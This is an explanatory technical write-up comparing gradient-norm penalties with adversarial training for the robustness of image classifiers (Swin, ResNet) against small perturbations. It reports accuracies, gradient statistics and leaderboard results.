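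The ReLU result fits the optimisation argument better than the argument about hidden slopes. A network with small gradients at the data but steep slopes nearby would classify clean images well and fail under attack. The penalised ReLU network misclassified 83% of clean images, so it had failed to learn the task. The experiment used only one penalty strength and one training recipe, and a weaker penalty might have trained successfully. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that gradient penalties worked about as well as adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a much smaller radius.

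The optimiser may also explain some of the earlier failures. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that, at the necessary penalty strength, even smooth networks collapsed when trained with too high an initial learning rate or with an optimiser that does not adapt its step size to each weight. They also increased the penalty gradually over the first five epochs, because the size of the gradient changes drastically early in training.

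### What the gradients of robust networks look like

The average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. For the adversarially trained network, it was 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. The second group includes images that the network misclassified without any attack, and the reported accuracies imply that these make up more than half of the group. Cross-entropy has a large gradient on such images because the network assigns a low probability to the right label, so the difference between 11 and 76 is weaker evidence than it seems that a small gradient makes an image robust.

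The adversarially trained network has large gradients on nearly all the clean images it misclassifies, while the penalised network has small gradients on many of the images it misclassifies. A small gradient on an image that is already misclassified does not improve robust accuracy, so part of the penalty's effect is wasted.

Over correctly and incorrectly classified images together, the two networks' derivatives are almost indistinguishable. The table gives averages for Swin-B. Normalised curvature is the spectral norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. The linearity error is the squared error from predicting the loss between two random points in the ball by linear interpolation.

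| Quantity | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm of the gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spectral norm of the Hessian | about 10⁶ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Normalised curvature | about 10⁴ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Linearity error within 4/255 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

From the first three rows, which describe the loss at the image itself, one would not predict any difference in robustness, yet the networks differ by 4.5 points under attack. They do differ in the last row, which uses points elsewhere in the ball, and in measurements along the path from each image to an attacked copy. The penalised network started that path with the lower loss, but its gradient and curvature rose faster and it ended with the higher loss. This suggests that the penalty makes the network somewhat too specialised to the exact images where the penalty controls the gradient.

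If so, penalising the gradient at other points should help. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Penalising the gradient at attacked images gave 56.5%. However, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started that run from the adversarially trained network and trained for one epoch, so most of this robustness came from adversarial training.

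### Concentrating gradients on image edges

Robust networks also have input gradients that resemble the image when viewed as pictures, whereas those of ordinary networks look like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this difference by correlating the log of the gradient's size at each pixel with the log of the image's edge strength there. The average correlation was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained network.

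To test whether this property causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained a network to have it. Their edge penalty maximises the cosine similarity between an edge map of the image and the gradient of one class's logit. The class is drawn at random, favouring those to which the network assigns higher probability. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the penalty does not limit the gradient's size. The resulting Swin-B reached 76.8% accuracy without an attack and 35.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the latter being about 62% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

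They conclude that the gradient's resemblance to the image directly causes robustness. Two variants of the experiment make this less clear. When they aligned the gradient of the loss instead of a logit, training made no progress. When they aligned the absolute value of the logit gradient, its similarity to the edges rose to 0.96 in a ResNet-50, but accuracy under a ten-step attack was only 2.8%. The gradients lay on the edges but switched sign rapidly from pixel to pixel. The successful version compares signed gradients with an edge map that is never negative, which discourages such switching. The smoothness of the gradient may therefore matter more than its position on the edges.

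The result shows that a network can gain some robustness without an explicit limit on gradient size, and that the same image-like pattern can accompany quite different levels of robustness. It does not show that gradient size is irrelevant. If no perturbation within 4/255 changes a network's prediction, its loss cannot rise much in any direction, so the edge penalty probably flattened the loss indirectly.

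The adversarially trained network also had many more near-zero gradient values than the penalised one, almost all in the green colour channel. But doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

A network with image-like gradients may also categorise images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to classify them. Seventeen other robust classifiers agreed with a participant's choice 67% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81% of the time.

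### Independent tests and current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, lists two of those seventeen classifiers as coming from the 2024 gradient study. Reznik and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The Swin-B scored 53.1%, which is within the sampling error of about 1.6 points of the 51.6% reported for the gradient penalty. The larger Swin-L scored 55.5%, while an adversarially trained Swin-L scored 62.3% on the same images. The two Swin-L networks had nearly equal clean accuracy, 79.6% and 79.7%. If the larger network was also trained with the gradient penalty, as seems likely, the gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training is wider for Swin-L than for Swin-B.

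Adversarial training has also improved on the baseline in the 2024 study. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the leaderboard and gives 62.1% as the highest AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, with 78.8% on clean images. The network is an adversarially trained Swin-L with MeanSparse, an operation added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's features. The 62.1% figure may be slightly too high, because on CIFAR-10 RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.3% under AutoAttack but 73.1% under a stronger attack designed for it.

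*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large vision transformer, adversarially trained on far more data (the web-scale set DataComp-1B), beat the previous ImageNet records for robust accuracy by 11.4 points under ℓ∞ attacks, 14.2 under ℓ2 and 12.9 under ℓ1. If the earlier ℓ∞ record was the 59.6% of an adversarially trained Swin-L, the new one is about 71%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not train with the gradient penalty at that scale, and they tested it only against ℓ∞ attacks.

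### How much robustness the penalty reproduces

Swin-B trained with the gradient penalty achieves 99% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack at radius 1/255, 98% at 2/255 and 92% at 4/255. The first two figures probably overstate the penalty's relative performance, because the adversarially trained network was trained at 4/255 and would do better at the smaller radii if trained at them. For the Swin-L networks in the independent test, the figure at 4/255 is 89%.

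The gap widens beyond 4/255. Under a 100-step attack, it stays below ten points at every radius up to 32/255, but a small gap is not very informative at the largest radii, where both networks approach zero accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 trained with the gradient penalty reaches 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 94% of the 42.1% they report for adversarial training. Their adversarially trained baseline was weak, with 69.8% clean accuracy and 48.9% under a 50-step attack. The penalised network reached 77.7% and 46.7% on the same measures, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already reached 81.9% and 50.0% with ten-step adversarial training of a similar network. The gradient penalty therefore comes close to adversarial training at 8/255 on small images too, but is less accurate than a well-tuned baseline both with and without an attack.
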